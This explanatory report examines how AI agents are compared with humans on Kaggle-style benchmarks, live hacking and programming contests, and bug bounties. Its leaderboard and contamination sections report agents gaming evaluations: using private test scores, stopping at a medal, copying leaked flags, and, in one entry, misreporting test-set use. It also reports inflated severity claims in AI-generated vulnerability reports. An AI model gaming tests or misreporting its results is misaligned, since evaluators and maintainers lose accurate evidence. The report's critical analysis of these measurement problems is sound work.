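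Grosnit and colleagues now place Agent K at the level of the median Kaggle Master, one rank below Grandmaster. They base this on its Elo-MMR rating of 1,694, which is calculated from its placings against other competitors. Agent K also submitted its predictions to Kaggle, so its scores don't depend on rewritten scoring programs, as those in MLE-bench do. But it had later tools than the people it was compared with, who competed under the original conditions.

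OpenAI could also have claimed that its model was a Kaggle grandmaster. On MLE-bench, o1-preview averaged seven gold-level results, two more than the rank requires. Chan and colleagues mentioned this but added that some of the competitions award no medals, that the benchmark's data and scoring differ slightly from the originals, and that agents often have better technology than the original entrants had.

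### Contamination and published solutions

An agent may benefit from the winners' published solutions because its model was trained on them or because it finds them online while it works.

Chan and colleagues tested in two ways whether GPT-4o did better on competitions because it had been trained on text about them. First, they measured its familiarity with each competition's main page and five most popular discussion posts. They used the average probability that GPT-4o gave to each successive piece of the text, because models tend to predict text more confidently if they were trained on it. If memory had helped, GPT-4o should have done better on familiar competitions, but they found no correlation. Then they rewrote all 75 competition descriptions to remove Kaggle's name and other clues. The medal rate was 8.5% with the original descriptions and 8.4% with the rewritten ones.

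These tests are reassuring about GPT-4o, but not about the agents that now earn medals in three-quarters of the competitions. GPT-4o was weak at this work and may have been unable to turn a remembered strategy into working code, but a stronger model might be able to. Rewriting a description also doesn't disguise the data, so a model might still recognise a competition from its file or column names. Chan and colleagues offer no guarantee about later models. In early experiments, they found the base version of GPT-4 could reproduce several rows of data from a well-known Kaggle competition about the *Titanic*.

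More recent evidence suggests that contamination is getting worse. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) cites audits in which an agent stated hidden test requirements it had not been given in 23% of its attempts, while the agent's predecessor never did. The paper also tested four publicly available models on 20 benchmarks by showing them a few examples and letting them continue. Some wrote out other questions from the same benchmark, complete with answers. This evidence isn't specific to Kaggle, but many Kaggle solutions have been public for years. *AgentGA* (2026), which uses a different set of old Kaggle competitions, warns that its models may have seen full solutions to some of them. It says its scores should be read as performance with whatever public knowledge the models already have.

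A submission to the MLE-bench leaderboard in early 2026 shows how hard it is to settle an individual case. In *Add DALPHA MLE-Bench Results*, BenMyoung reported that an agent from the company Dalpha had earned medals in AI4Code, a competition to put the parts of a programming notebook in the right order. The agent scored between 0.855 and 0.861, above the bronze threshold of 0.853. Another user checked the 190 other results for this competition and found none above 0.836.

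That user then compared Dalpha's published code with the winning solution from 2022 and found the same six design elements in both, though Dalpha's version used a newer language model. The second-place solution had worked quite differently. Dalpha said that its agent had not searched the web, and credited its success to the way the agent changes approach when it stops improving. The user did not allege cheating, but pointed out that a model could have learned the winning design from public Kaggle posts in training. The benchmark's plagiarism detector would probably miss this, because it looks for similar code and the agent could have written new code for the same design.

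Jin and colleagues note that an agent that searches the web could find the winners' own accounts of the competition it is trying to solve. Excluding that competition by name may not be enough, because entries in a later edition may reuse its solutions. For example, one of the gold-medal entries in the second AI Mathematical Olympiad competition on Kaggle reuses code from the winner of the first. Chen and colleagues' agent, which reached 76.0%, searches the web for methods before it builds its first solution.

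Searching for help can also be legitimate, since human entrants study earlier competitions. Jin and colleagues tried to measure how much this alone helps. They gave an agent lessons from 148 competitions and tested it on 12 others, after making sure that none of the 148 could have drawn on solutions to the 12. The lessons more than doubled the agent's average score on a common scale across the tasks. This suggests that much of what helps an agent win at Kaggle is transferable knowledge, so a high medal rate doesn't necessarily mean that it has memorised the answers.

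### The leaderboard dispute

Kaggle keeps the test answers private during a live competition, but teams run MLE-bench on their own computers, where the answers and the scoring program are also stored. Each team has to prevent its agent from using the answers, and other people have to trust that it did.

In February 2026, hundredwz submitted results and source code for LoongFlow, an agent from the Chinese company Baidu, in *Add LoongFlow MLE-Bench Results (Open Source)* (hundredwz, 2026). LoongFlow develops many solutions in parallel and builds on the ones that score best. The user AtrixTang objected that the scores guiding this search came from the private test set, so the agent was in effect "measuring search efficiency over a leaked answer key", and asked for a separate leaderboard for such entries. Another user pointed out that nobody could tell whether teams that kept their code secret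 were doing the same. Joe Needham, one of the benchmark's maintainers, replied that teams did not have to publish their code, but that the leaderboard showed whether they had. He accepted the entry on 20 February.

Clark's trials suggest how much test scores can help an agent. In the literacy contest, Claude Code worked without them, misjudged which of its versions was better, and submitted one that placed 33rd of 37 instead of one that would have placed 19th. In four of the six trials, the agent would have placed higher if it had used test scores just to choose among its finished versions. LoongFlow used them throughout the run, which could help considerably more.

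The maintainers later moved LoongFlow to a separate table. They also moved Disarray, which had the highest medal rate (77.8%) and whose developers had said that it used feedback from the test set. In March, another user reviewed the published code and reports for the remaining entries. According to this user, the code behind Famou-Agent, which then led the main leaderboard with 64.4%, also used test scores to decide which solutions to develop, with a bonus for each medal. Famou-Agent's team had said that the agent relied only on separate validation data. A third agent, KAPSO, stopped as soon as the scoring program reported a medal, as its developers had disclosed in their paper. This makes a single run resemble the best of several attempts, because the agent can keep trying until one succeeds.

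Both agents had stayed on the main leaderboard. The user argued that the maintainers were penalising teams for being open, because the maintainers could not check teams that published nothing. Of the 28 entries on the main leaderboard, 15 came with complete code, 8 with partial material and 5 with neither code nor a report. The user proposed returning all entries to one table, with extra columns for hardware, outside knowledge and use of the test set.

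This would be fairer to teams that disclose their methods, and readers could see that one entry had several times the computing power of another. But for the 13 entries without complete code, the new columns would still depend largely on what the teams chose to report. The columns also wouldn't show how much of a score came from seeing the test results. It would be more reliable for the maintainers to keep the answers on their own server and score each team's final file themselves, much as Kaggle does. The maintainers would also need to stop agents from finding the answers in the public training data that the new test sets come from.

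The MLE-bench maintainers paused new submissions on 24 April 2026, according to *Add Orze MLE-bench Lite results (90.91%, #1 on Lite)* (warlockee, 2026). That entry was submitted three weeks later and opens by declaring that the agent received no information from the test set during its run. Dalpha decided to wait for the new criteria before updating its submission. Jin and colleagues wrote in October that the maintainers had stopped accepting entries so that results would stay fair and comparable.

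The record rates from October and November therefore come from research papers, each with its own time limits and hardware. *Praxist* (2026) deals with this by comparing only agents that its researchers ran themselves, on the same group of machines and with the same scoring program, and leaving out the public leaderboard.

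## Live competitions in hacking, programming and machine learning

A live competition avoids several of MLE-bench's problems. The organisers write new tasks, so a model can't have seen published solutions in training, and they keep the answers on their own servers. All entrants have the same time limit, and a program scores their work. The other entrants are also trying to win, so they can respond to a strong AI system, whereas the scores on a saved leaderboard are fixed.

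AI agents can score much lower on new tasks than on old ones. *From mayhem to multi-agent hackers* (Shapira, 2026) describes an experiment called CTFusion, which tested three models on old capture-the-flag challenges and in five live contests. On average, the agents solved 14.4% of the old challenges but only 6.3% of the live ones. When the researchers gave one agent web search, its score on the old challenges rose from 12.59% to 24.07%, and they found 63 cases in its logs where it had copied a published flag. The live challenges may also have been harder, so leaked answers may not explain the whole gap.

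### How the scoring works

Many capture-the-flag contests lower the value of a challenge as more teams solve it. In *KAIST AI해커 7위...수시로 순위 변경*, the Korean reporter 김 (2026) describes this system at Codegate, an annual contest in Seoul. Suppose a challenge is worth 500 points when one team has solved it and 100 points when 20 teams have. The first team's score for that challenge would usually drop to 100 too. An agent that solves the easy challenges quickly can therefore climb the ranking early and fall later. In contests run by Hack The Box, a company that hosts hacking exercises, speed breaks ties between teams that have solved the same number of challenges.

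In the final at DEF CON, a large hacking conference in Las Vegas, teams attack each other's systems to steal flags while keeping their own services running. According to 서울신문's *SK쉴더스 EQST, 글로벌 AI 보안 역량 입증* (2026), the 2026 final combined this format with "king of the hill" tasks, in which teams compete directly for the upper hand. A team's score in the final therefore depends on its opponents' play as well as its own skill.

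AtCoder, a Japanese company that runs programming contests, holds its World Tour Finals in two divisions. Problems in the Algorithm division have exact answers. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* lists five of them, worth 900, 900, 1,500, 2,500 and 2,500 points, or 8,300 in total. If two entrants have the same points, the one with the lower penalty ranks higher:

penalty = minutes taken to reach the current score + 5 × incorrect attempts

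An entrant who reached 1,800 points after 100 minutes with four incorrect attempts would have a penalty of 120 minutes. They would rank below someone who reached the same score in 115 minutes with no incorrect attempts.

Entrants in the Heuristic division compete to find the best solution they can to a single open-ended problem. Under the rules in AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic*, they can resubmit every five minutes and see a provisional ranking. After the contest, AtCoder ranks entrants by running each one's last working submission on new inputs. As on Kaggle, a program that fits the provisional inputs too closely may drop in the final ranking.

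### OpenAI at the AtCoder finals

OpenAI's model came second to Przemysław Dębiak, a Polish programmer known as Psyho, in AtCoder's ten-hour 2025 Heuristic final. AtCoder had announced that the contest would include a "Humans vs AI" exhibition match with OpenAI as a sponsor. GovTech's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions?* (2025) gives Dębiak's score as about 1.81 trillion points and the model's as 1.65 trillion, a margin of 9.5%. These points come from a formula specific to that problem, so the percentage doesn't measure the difference in skill.

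The Decoder's *An OpenAI AI model finished second in the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals* reports that the model ran entirely on its own under the same rules as the human finalists. OpenAI did not say which model it used.

In 2026, OpenAI won both divisions. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports that the organisers had chosen a Heuristic problem intended to favour people. Dębiak guessed that people would have needed several more days of work to catch up with the AI. The contest lasted two days, with no submissions between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m. That rule alone doesn't prevent overnight work, so an agent may have gained extra hours while its rivals slept.

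The Algorithm final followed the next day and lasted seven hours. OpenAI's system solved all five problems and scored 8,300 points, while the human runner-up scored 4,300, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026). No human solved the third or fifth problem, so the runner-up must have solved the other three. Different problems were difficult for the AI, which solved the third quickly but needed about three hours for the fourth.

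For the human field, AtCoder had invited the 12 people with the best results in its top-level Algorithm contests during 2025. Borys Minaiev, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, said that the AI system had no internet access. He described it as a model comparable to GPT-5.6, with a small harness that let it use more computing power during the contest. He did not say how much it used, so the result does not show how much the system cost to run.

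OpenAI's second place in 2025 was in the Heuristic division, while its 8,300 points came in the Algorithm division, which it did not enter in 2025, so the two results are not directly comparable. The two Heuristic finals are, and there OpenAI went from a narrow defeat to a clear win.

Sakana AI, a Japanese AI company, reports that its ALE-Agent won one of AtCoder's regular contests, AtCoder Heuristic Contest 058, ahead of 804 people. In four hours, it found an algorithm that did better than the problem setters' intended solution. The contest had more entrants than the finals but was less selective.

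At the 2025 finals of the ICPC, the main programming contest for university teams, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems and would have placed first. The Decoder reports that GPT-5 solved 11 and an experimental model solved the last one on its ninth submission. No human team solved that problem. Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached gold-medal level.

### Capture-the-flag contests in 2025

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, held an AI-against-human contest with Hack The Box in March 2025. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) reports that 403 teams registered and 158 solved at least one of the 20 challenges. Seven AI agents competed without human help. Four of them solved 19 challenges, and the best, CAI, ranked 20th.

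The choice of challenges helped the agents. Palisade used only challenges in cryptography and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code), all of which could be solved on the agent's own machine. The organisers set the difficulty so that one of their own agents would solve about half of them.

A week later, agents did much worse in Cyber Apocalypse, a broader Hack The Box contest with 8,129 human teams. CAI solved 20 of 62 challenges and ranked 859th. Palisade's three agents solved between two and five, largely because about two-thirds of the challenges required contact with another machine and Palisade had not built its software for that. Petrov and Volkov estimate that agents could solve challenges that took a typical human participant about an hour. Their estimate covers only the agents that entered, and better-equipped agents using the same models might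 have solved more.

Anthropic tested Claude in seven contests that year. The table gives the results from Anthropic's *Claude is competitive with humans in (some) cyber competitions* (2025). In the two collegiate contests, teams defended computer networks against human attackers instead of collecting flags.

| Contest | Claude's place | Challenges solved | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collegiate defence, qualifier | 10th of 28 | — | Attackers targeted Claude less aggressively |
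| PicoCTF, for secondary schools | 297th of 10,460 | 32 of 41 | A researcher entered some challenges by hand |
| AI vs. Humans | 30th of 161 | 19 of 20 | Claude started 32 minutes late |
| Collegiate defence, regional | 6th of 9 | — | Claude had no physical devices to defend |
| PlaidCTF | — | 0 | About 70% of teams also solved nothing |
| DEF CON qualifier | — | 0 | Top teams compete here for a place in the final |
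| Airbnb's contest for technology companies | 39th of about 180 | 15 of 30 | Claude was 4th after an hour |

The two zeros make this record more informative than a single good result. Together, the results show that in early 2025 Claude could handle many beginner and intermediate challenges but not the hardest contests. The Airbnb event showed the same limit, as Claude solved 13 challenges in the first hour and only two more over the next two days.

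Some of Claude's failures had little to do with hacking skill. In one defence contest, a server displayed an animated aquarium whenever anyone logged in. The fish images filled Claude's working memory, and after summarising them it lost track of the login attempt. In the AI vs. Humans contest, Claude started late because the Anthropic researcher responsible for starting it was moving house. Anthropic calculates that starting on time would have moved Claude from fourth to first among the AI teams.

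Palisade's published ranking lists an entry called FCT, from an unnamed leading AI laboratory, in 30th place with 19 challenges solved. Readers can connect the entry to Anthropic only because the company later disclosed a matching result.

In November 2025, Hack The Box held NeuroGrid, a 72-hour contest with separate human-only and AI categories. People supervised the AI teams' agents, so those teams' results do not measure autonomous AI. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* (2026) covers the 958 human-only teams and 120 AI teams that attempted at least one of the 36 challenges. The AI teams solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of the human-only teams, but the ratio was only 1.69 among the top 5% of teams. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (2026) reports that the best human team solved all 36 challenges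 and the best AI team solved 32.

Teams chose which category to enter, so the 3.2 figure doesn't show how much AI would help a typical team. People who can set up a working agent may already be better hackers than those who can't. The smaller gap among the top teams is consistent with this, though it could also mean that AI helps experts less.

### Codegate and DEF CON in 2026

An autonomous agent from KAIST, a South Korean university, competed in Codegate's 2026 final for 24 hours without human intervention. It faced 20 human teams, most of which had earned their places in a qualifying round. The agent took part as a special guest, according to The Korea Times' *Mind against machine* (2026). 유 (2026) reports in *해킹대회 첫 출전한 'AI해커' 성적표 18위···사람 넘기엔 아직* that the agent was 18th after one hour, 7th after four hours and 18th at the end.

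An organiser told 김 that many teams had solved challenges but were still checking their answers before submitting them, so the agent's 7th place probably overstated how well it was doing. 유 presents the agent's final rank as evidence that AI still can't match human strategy and judgment, but also reports that the way teams combined several AI models helped decide who won. The agent therefore lost to people who were using AI, and its rank doesn't show how it would have done against people working without AI. 김 does not say which model the agent used or how much computing power it had.

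The qualifier for DEF CON's 2026 hacking competition drew 686 teams, and 12 reached the final. 이 reports in *韓 화이트해커, 데프콘 CTF 34에서 2위·3위 달성* that the organisers penalised teams for solving qualifier challenges with AI alone but allowed unlimited AI use in the final. The final ranking therefore reflects an unknown mix of human skill and AI assistance.

Other contests at the conference made the AI's role clearer. In one, about 200 teams designed agents that then attempted the challenges. The South Korean security company SK Shieldus finished fifth after choosing models for different types of challenge and adjusting how its agent behaved. In a car-hacking contest, another South Korean security company, AUTOCRYPT, beat 83 teams by having several agents search for flaws while its researchers reviewed the findings and chose what to try next. It finished every challenge in 25 of the 50 hours available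 (AUTOCRYPT, 2026). The company published this account to promote its products and did not estimate how its researchers would have done without the agents.

### Autonomous and assisted entries in machine learning

OpenAI held a machine learning contest called Parameter Golf from 18 March to 30 April 2026, according to the official terms. Entrants had ten minutes on eight H100 graphics processors to train the best language model they could. The model and its training code together had to fit in 16 megabytes. The score was the number of bits the model needed to encode each byte of unseen text, so lower was better.

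Aiden, an agent built by the company Weco, set 7 of the 47 accepted records, according to AI Engineer's *How Autoresearch Is Changing ML Research*. The contest had roughly 1,000 participants and 2,000 submissions. PulseAugur's *AI agent tops OpenAI hiring competition with autonomous research* reports that Aiden ran independently for 22 days and set more records than any human participant. Aiden and the human participants built on each other's work.

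A record only had to improve on the best score so far, so the entrant with the most records did not necessarily win. The final winner was a participant called codemath3000, with a score of 1.0565, according to Runpod, which sponsored the contest. OpenAI's starting model scored 1.22. If the 47 records account for the whole improvement between those two scores, each improved the score by about 0.0035 on average. Entrants had reached 1.1228 within five days, so most later records must have been small improvements. The number of records is therefore a better measure of how often Aiden found an improvement than of how much it contributed.

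OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* reports that staff reproduced every record, so the records are reliable. Staff also had to decide whether unusual methods followed the rules, which a scoring program could not do. When an invalid submission scored well, other entrants' agents sometimes copied the idea and built on it. Hundreds of submissions arrived on some days, so OpenAI built an AI tool to flag the ones that people should check.

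Most of Aiden's rivals also used AI. OpenAI says the vast majority of submitters mentioned coding agents. The contest is therefore good evidence that an autonomous agent can compete with people who use AI, but little evidence of how it would compare with people working without AI.

A person assisted by AI agents won Kaggle's March 2026 Playground competition, in which entrants had to predict which customers would leave a telephone company. In NVIDIA's *Winning a Kaggle Competition with Generative AI–Assisted Coding*, the winner describes guiding GPT-5.4 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 through an established competition method. The agents wrote more than 600,000 lines of code and ran 850 experiments, and the final entry combined 150 of the resulting models.

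The win shows how much experimentation one skilled person can direct with AI, but not that the agents could have won alone, because the person supplied the overall method and sometimes the ideas. NVIDIA sells the processors that made the experiments fast, so it had a commercial reason to emphasise the processors' role. A useful comparison would test the same models on the same budget and data, with and without the human guide.

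Human help can also lower a result, so an assisted result can understate what the AI could do as well as overstate it. *From Assistance to Autonomy* describes a live hacking contest in which 41 of the 95 participants joined a study of AI assistance. The researchers also ran four autonomous agents on the same challenges. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) reports that poor prompts and missing context from the human players often limited the results more than the model's reasoning did. Anthropic saw something similar in PicoCTF, where Claude's progress was slowest while a researcher was entering challenges by hand.

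### Parallel attempts and unequal fields

An AI system can work on many challenges at once, or attempt the same one many times. Repeated attempts are more useful in capture-the-flag contests than on Kaggle, because the scoreboard confirms a correct flag immediately. If the attempts were independent, an agent that succeeds 20% of the time would have an 89% chance of at least one success in ten (1 − 0.8¹⁰). But attempts by the same model tend to fail for the same reasons, so the benefit is usually smaller.

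Veria Labs used this approach at the BSidesSF contest in 2026. Its system ran several models on each challenge in separate computing environments and passed useful findings between them. Shapira reports that it placed first of 688 teams, but 16 teams tied with the maximum score, and the contest's ordering rules put Veria Labs ahead of the other 15.

Human teams also divide up the work, but their size is limited. Airbnb's contest allowed five members per team, whereas Claude can run in as many copies as Anthropic will pay for. In March 2026, two Anthropic research fellows entered 30 to 40 Claude agents as a single team in a collegiate defence contest. *When the Swarm Met the Swarm* (qweary, 2026) reports that the agents defended the same infrastructure as the student teams, which makes the comparison fairer than Claude's 2025 attempt. But a team of 30 agents still has more members than a student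 team. Reporting the cost and the number of copies would help readers judge how much a team's rank depended on its scale.

Guest status matters less if the guest faces the same problems and rules as the other competitors, but it lets an AI skip the qualifying rounds, where a bad day might have eliminated it. OpenAI's system faced the same Algorithm problems as the human finalists in 2026, so its guest place does not undermine its score. KAIST's agent also scored its own points at Codegate, but its place in the final wasn't evidence that it could have qualified against hundreds of teams.

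An AI's percentile also depends on which teams the organisers count, and including teams that registered but never seriously tried makes the AI look better than it is. CAI's 20th place in Palisade's contest put it in the top 5% of registered teams, but only in the top 13% of teams that solved anything. In Cyber Apocalypse, it was in roughly the top 10% of registered teams and the top 21% of teams that solved anything.

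The AI entrants in a competition can be unrepresentative too. Palisade invited nine startups that build AI hacking tools, and none accepted. Petrov and Volkov suggest that these companies had no need to prove themselves publicly, or preferred to do so through bug bounties. The contest may therefore have understated how well the best AI systems could hack at the time.

### When human contestants use AI

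Comparing AI systems with human rankings gets harder as contestants adopt AI. In Hack The Box's 2026 Global Cyber Skills Benchmark, 17 of the top 25 teams had accounts designated for AI agents, according to Help Net Security. Fifteen teams completed every challenge, up from three in 2025 and two in 2024. The median solve came 13.8 hours into the contest, compared with 26 hours in 2024. Hack The Box also changed the challenges, and different teams took part, so these figures don't show how much of the change came from AI. But the field changed enough that a team's rank in 2026 isn't directly comparable with the same rank in 2024.

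*Announcing the Save CTFs Fund*, by the security company OtterSec, argues that AI has weakened the link between skill and results. According to the company, beginners with AI now start with high scores, and skill makes a large difference only among the very best players. If this is right, a middle ranking is weak evidence of an agent's skill relative to humans, because an unaided expert might finish below a beginner with a good agent.

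Some organisers have responded by banning AI. LakeCTF's *The no-LLM policy* forbids every form of generative AI, including code completion, because the organisers think beginners lose the motivation to learn when others can solve challenges instantly. UMassCTF instead created an "Old Fashioned" division in 2026 for teams that don't use autonomous agents. At KalmarCTF, teams could declare that they used little AI and appear on a separate scoreboard. sylvie, who helped organise another contest that spring, notes that this scoreboard carried no prizes, so teams had little reason to lie.

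At the other extreme, the rules of a 2026 DEF CON contest, set out in OWASP's *The Fine Print*, encourage entrants to use AI to find and repair flaws but forbid mass submissions and attacks on the scoring system. All entrants may therefore use AI, but the rules don't equalize how much they can spend on it.

Rules that depend on honesty are hard to enforce online. In *CTFs and AI*, cryptax points out that teams can enter the wrong division, or get around a ban on suspiciously fast solutions by waiting before they submit. NorthSec asked players in 2026 to report AI use when they submitted a flag, but players could lie or disagree about what counted as help. An in-person contest would give evaluators a better human baseline, because organisers can supply the computers and restrict internet access.

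## Accepted vulnerability reports and bug bounties

In a bug bounty programme, nobody knows in advance whether there is a flaw to find, whereas the organisers of a capture-the-flag contest plant the flaws and know what a solution looks like. Each bug bounty report also has to pass several checks, so an AI system's acceptance rate depends on which checks the evaluator counts.

### From submission to public record

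The table lists the stages in a typical programme. The order varies, and a small project may handle several stages at once.

| Stage | Who decides | What "accepted" would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Submission | The reporter, within the programme's rules | Someone will read the report |
| Triage | The platform's triage team or the project's security team | The flaw is real and in scope |
| Duplicate check | Usually the same team | Nobody reported the flaw earlier |
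| Severity | The programme's owner, sometimes with the reporter | The flaw is serious enough to count |
| Fix | The company's engineers or the project's maintainers | A repair is in the code |
| Payment | Whoever funds the bounty | The flaw was worth money to the funder |
| Public identifier | An authorised numbering body, sometimes the project itself | The flaw has an entry in the public record |

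curl, a free program and code library for transferring data over the internet, is a good place to follow a report through these stages. curl publishes every report it receives, valid or not, once it has dealt with it. Daniel Stenberg, its lead developer, explains the process in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025).

In 2025, curl received three or four reports a week, and someone on its seven-person security team usually replied within an hour. The team then tested the claim, which took from a few hours to several days. It closed most reports at this stage and moved ordinary bugs to a public list. When it confirmed a vulnerability, it agreed with the reporter on a severity of low, medium, high or critical. The team had confirmed roughly eighty vulnerabilities over about five years and rated only two above medium.

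Severity is partly a matter of opinion. The curl project refuses to use CVSS, the standard numerical scale, but other organisations publish their own CVSS scores for curl's flaws, so one flaw can have several ratings. Claude seems to rate its findings as more severe than maintainers do. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites a comparison in which Claude rated 91.5% of findings critical or high, compared with 51.3% for maintainers.

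curl fixed low and medium flaws in ordinary pull requests that did not mention security, and released the fix with the next version, at most eight weeks later. With the release, it published an advisory and a CVE number, which identifies the flaw in a catalogue that security staff use worldwide. Only then could the reporter claim money from the Internet Bug Bounty, a separate programme that paid according to severity. An evaluator who counted payments would have had to wait weeks, and would have learned little that the severity rating had not already shown.

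The curl project has the authority to issue CVE numbers for its own flaws, so a number isn't an outside opinion on a curl flaw. Refusing a number is harder because, as Stenberg explains in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), the CVE system has an appeals process, and someone else will issue the number if curl withholds it from a real vulnerability.

### XBOW's place in the HackerOne ranking

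XBOW sells an AI system, also called XBOW, that tests the security of websites. In 2025 the system reached first place in HackerOne's US ranking. The company had already tried it on capture-the-flag challenges and open-source code, and wanted to see how it would do on live websites when it couldn't see their source code.

XBOW's *The Road to Top 1* gives the results of nearly 1,060 reports. Programmes had resolved 130 and marked another 303 as triaged, which mostly meant that they acknowledged the flaw but did not go on to resolve it. Another 33 were new and 125 were pending. Of the rest, 208 were duplicates, 209 were informative (requiring no action) and 36 were not applicable. These figures add up to 1,044, about 16 short of the total.

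If "accepted" means resolved or triaged, programmes accepted 433 reports. The acceptance rate then depends on the denominator:

| Denominator | Reports | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| Everything submitted | 1,060 | 40.8% |
| Reports with a decision | 886 | 48.9% |
| Reports with a decision, without duplicates | 678 | 63.9% |

The rate for all submissions can only rise as programmes review the pending reports. The 48.9% figure best indicates how often a programme that reads one of XBOW's reports will find it useful. The 63.9% figure better reflects the system's skill, since a duplicate can describe a real flaw that someone else reported first. A stricter evaluator could count only resolved flaws, which make up 12.3% of submissions.

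XBOW's own figures contradict its claim that programme owners confirmed every submission as a real and actionable issue. Its severity figures also include reports that were not accepted. Owners rated 885 reports from the previous 90 days, including 54 as critical and 242 as high. Even if programmes accept every new, pending and missing report, the total accepted will be 607, so at least 278 of the ratings must belong to reports that ended as duplicates, informative or not applicable.

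XBOW didn't need a high acceptance rate to top the ranking, because reputation points add up. HackerOne gives 7 points for a resolved flaw and deducts 5 for an invalid report. A researcher with 20 reports, all resolved, would have 140 points, while one with 200 reports, half resolved and half invalid, would have 200 and rank higher. This scoring suits XBOW because it can scan thousands of websites at once. However, established researchers could also still earn points from reports they had submitted in earlier quarters, which put XBOW at a disadvantage.

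The company kept its error rate down with "validators" that check each finding before anyone submits it. Some use a language model and others are ordinary programs. To check a claim that an attacker could run code in a visitor's browser, for example, a validator opens the page in a browser and tests whether the code runs. This kind of check is much more reliable than asking a model to judge the claim, but it can't show whether somebody else has already reported the flaw or whether the owner cares about it. Duplicates and informative reports account for 417 of the 453 reports that ended without acceptance.

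XBOW's security team also reviewed every report before submission, to comply with HackerOne's policy on automated tools. The company describes the findings as fully automated, but doesn't say how many its reviewers held back. If they had discarded 500 bad findings, the system's own acceptance rate would have been 433 out of 1,560, or 27.8%, instead of 40.8%. The published results therefore measure the system and its reviewers together. They also come from promising websites that XBOW selected, using software and some manual work to sort through programmes' rules. This selection wasn't perfect, and one programme that banned automatic scanners removed XBOW.

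### curl before and after its bounty

curl's acceptance rate fell and recovered within about two years, during which the project changed its rules and AI models improved.

| Period | Volume of reports | Share confirmed as vulnerabilities | Bounty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 and earlier | Less than half of 2025's | Over 15% | Yes |
| 2025 | Three or four a week by September | Below 5% | Yes |
| April 2026 | About double 2025's | 15–16% | No |

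The project tried milder measures before it stopped paying. According to LWN, a news site about Linux and open-source software, the project asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Bans failed because people could open new accounts. Public shaming helped somewhat, but bad reports kept coming.

curl ended the bounty at the end of January 2026, took reports on GitHub for a short time and returned to HackerOne in March. By April, Stenberg could write in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that junk reports were no longer a problem. Many of the reports that curl didn't confirm as vulnerabilities still identified ordinary bugs.

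The team's work did not get lighter when the confirmation rate recovered. In the time it took to receive 100 reports in 2025, curl confirmed fewer than five vulnerabilities. With twice as many reports and a rate of 15.5%, it would confirm 31 in the same time, more than six times as many, but it would also have to handle 169 reports that were not vulnerabilities, up from 95 to 100. By November 2026, curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year, about as many as in the five years before September 2025.

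Ending the bounty probably helped, because people who hoped for easy money lost their reason to send unchecked reports. But AI tools were also getting better. Stenberg writes that almost every report now shows signs of AI use, so the 2025 collapse can't mean that AI-assisted reports are always bad. In an informal poll, people from more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, told him they had seen the same trend, and it's unlikely that all of them had just ended a bounty. An acceptance rate also depends on who submits reports, and curl's changes affected that too.

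In October, curl began asking researchers to report low- and medium-severity flaws publicly on GitHub. If such a report arrives on HackerOne, the team closes it as informative and asks the reporter to resubmit it on GitHub. Stenberg says that over 90% of submissions in recent years were below high severity, so an evaluator who relied on HackerOne's statuses would count most of curl's real vulnerabilities as failures.

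Stenberg also wants to reject more reports of flaws that would never affect a real application, such as those that require bizarre combinations of options. The same report might therefore count as a vulnerability in April and as an ordinary bug in November. Stenberg (2026), in *Scrutinize our assessments*, also invites outsiders to comment on reports and says the team can reconsider a dismissal if someone makes a convincing argument.

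### What Claude confirmed and what curl confirmed

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at finding security flaws to release publicly right away. Anthropic gave selected companies and open-source projects early access through Project Glasswing. Stenberg accepted an offer of access for curl, but after some delay someone else ran the scan and sent him the results, which he describes in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026).

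The scan covered 178,000 lines of code and produced five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of work, curl's security team confirmed one as a low-severity vulnerability and judged another to be an ordinary bug. The other three were false positives, because they concerned shortcomings that curl's documentation already describes.

Claude had checked each finding by rereading the source code. Running the code might not have prevented the three false positives, since curl could have behaved as Claude predicted. The disagreement was about what users can expect from the software, which is largely for the maintainers to decide. Claude was more accurate about bugs it didn't present as security problems. It listed about twenty, and Stenberg found barely any false positives among them.

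Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was mostly marketing, though he acknowledged that it might do better on other software. One vulnerability is weak evidence either way. Other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, so many of the easier flaws were gone before Mythos searched the code, and it would probably have found more if it had gone first.

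A larger test followed in November, after curl joined Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a free service that scans open-source projects and sends them the results without human review. Claude reported 45 vulnerabilities, one of medium severity and 44 low. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the team confirmed five, all low severity. It classed another 36 as ordinary bugs and three as not bugs. The last report had the problem backwards, and its proposed fix would have introduced the vulnerability it described.

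By curl's definition of a vulnerability, Claude was right about 5 of the 45 reports (11.1%), but 41 (91%) identified something that needed fixing. Ordinary bugs made up 80% of this batch, compared with about 43% of vulnerability reports earlier in the year. Stenberg thinks the reports were of high quality but labelled bugs as vulnerabilities far too readily. He also notes that curl had raised its standard by then, so the 11.1% isn't directly comparable with the 15–16% from April.

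Professional testers had judged the scanner's findings much more favourably than curl's team did. Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) reports that they assessed 97 findings that an early version of the scanner had rated high or critical. They judged that 85 met Anthropic's criteria for disclosure, 11 were genuine but duplicates, and one was invalid. Some of the difference must come from the findings themselves, since curl received almost nothing above low severity. But the testers also applied Anthropic's criteria, while curl's team applied its own and will have to maintain whatever it changes.

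### Google's pause

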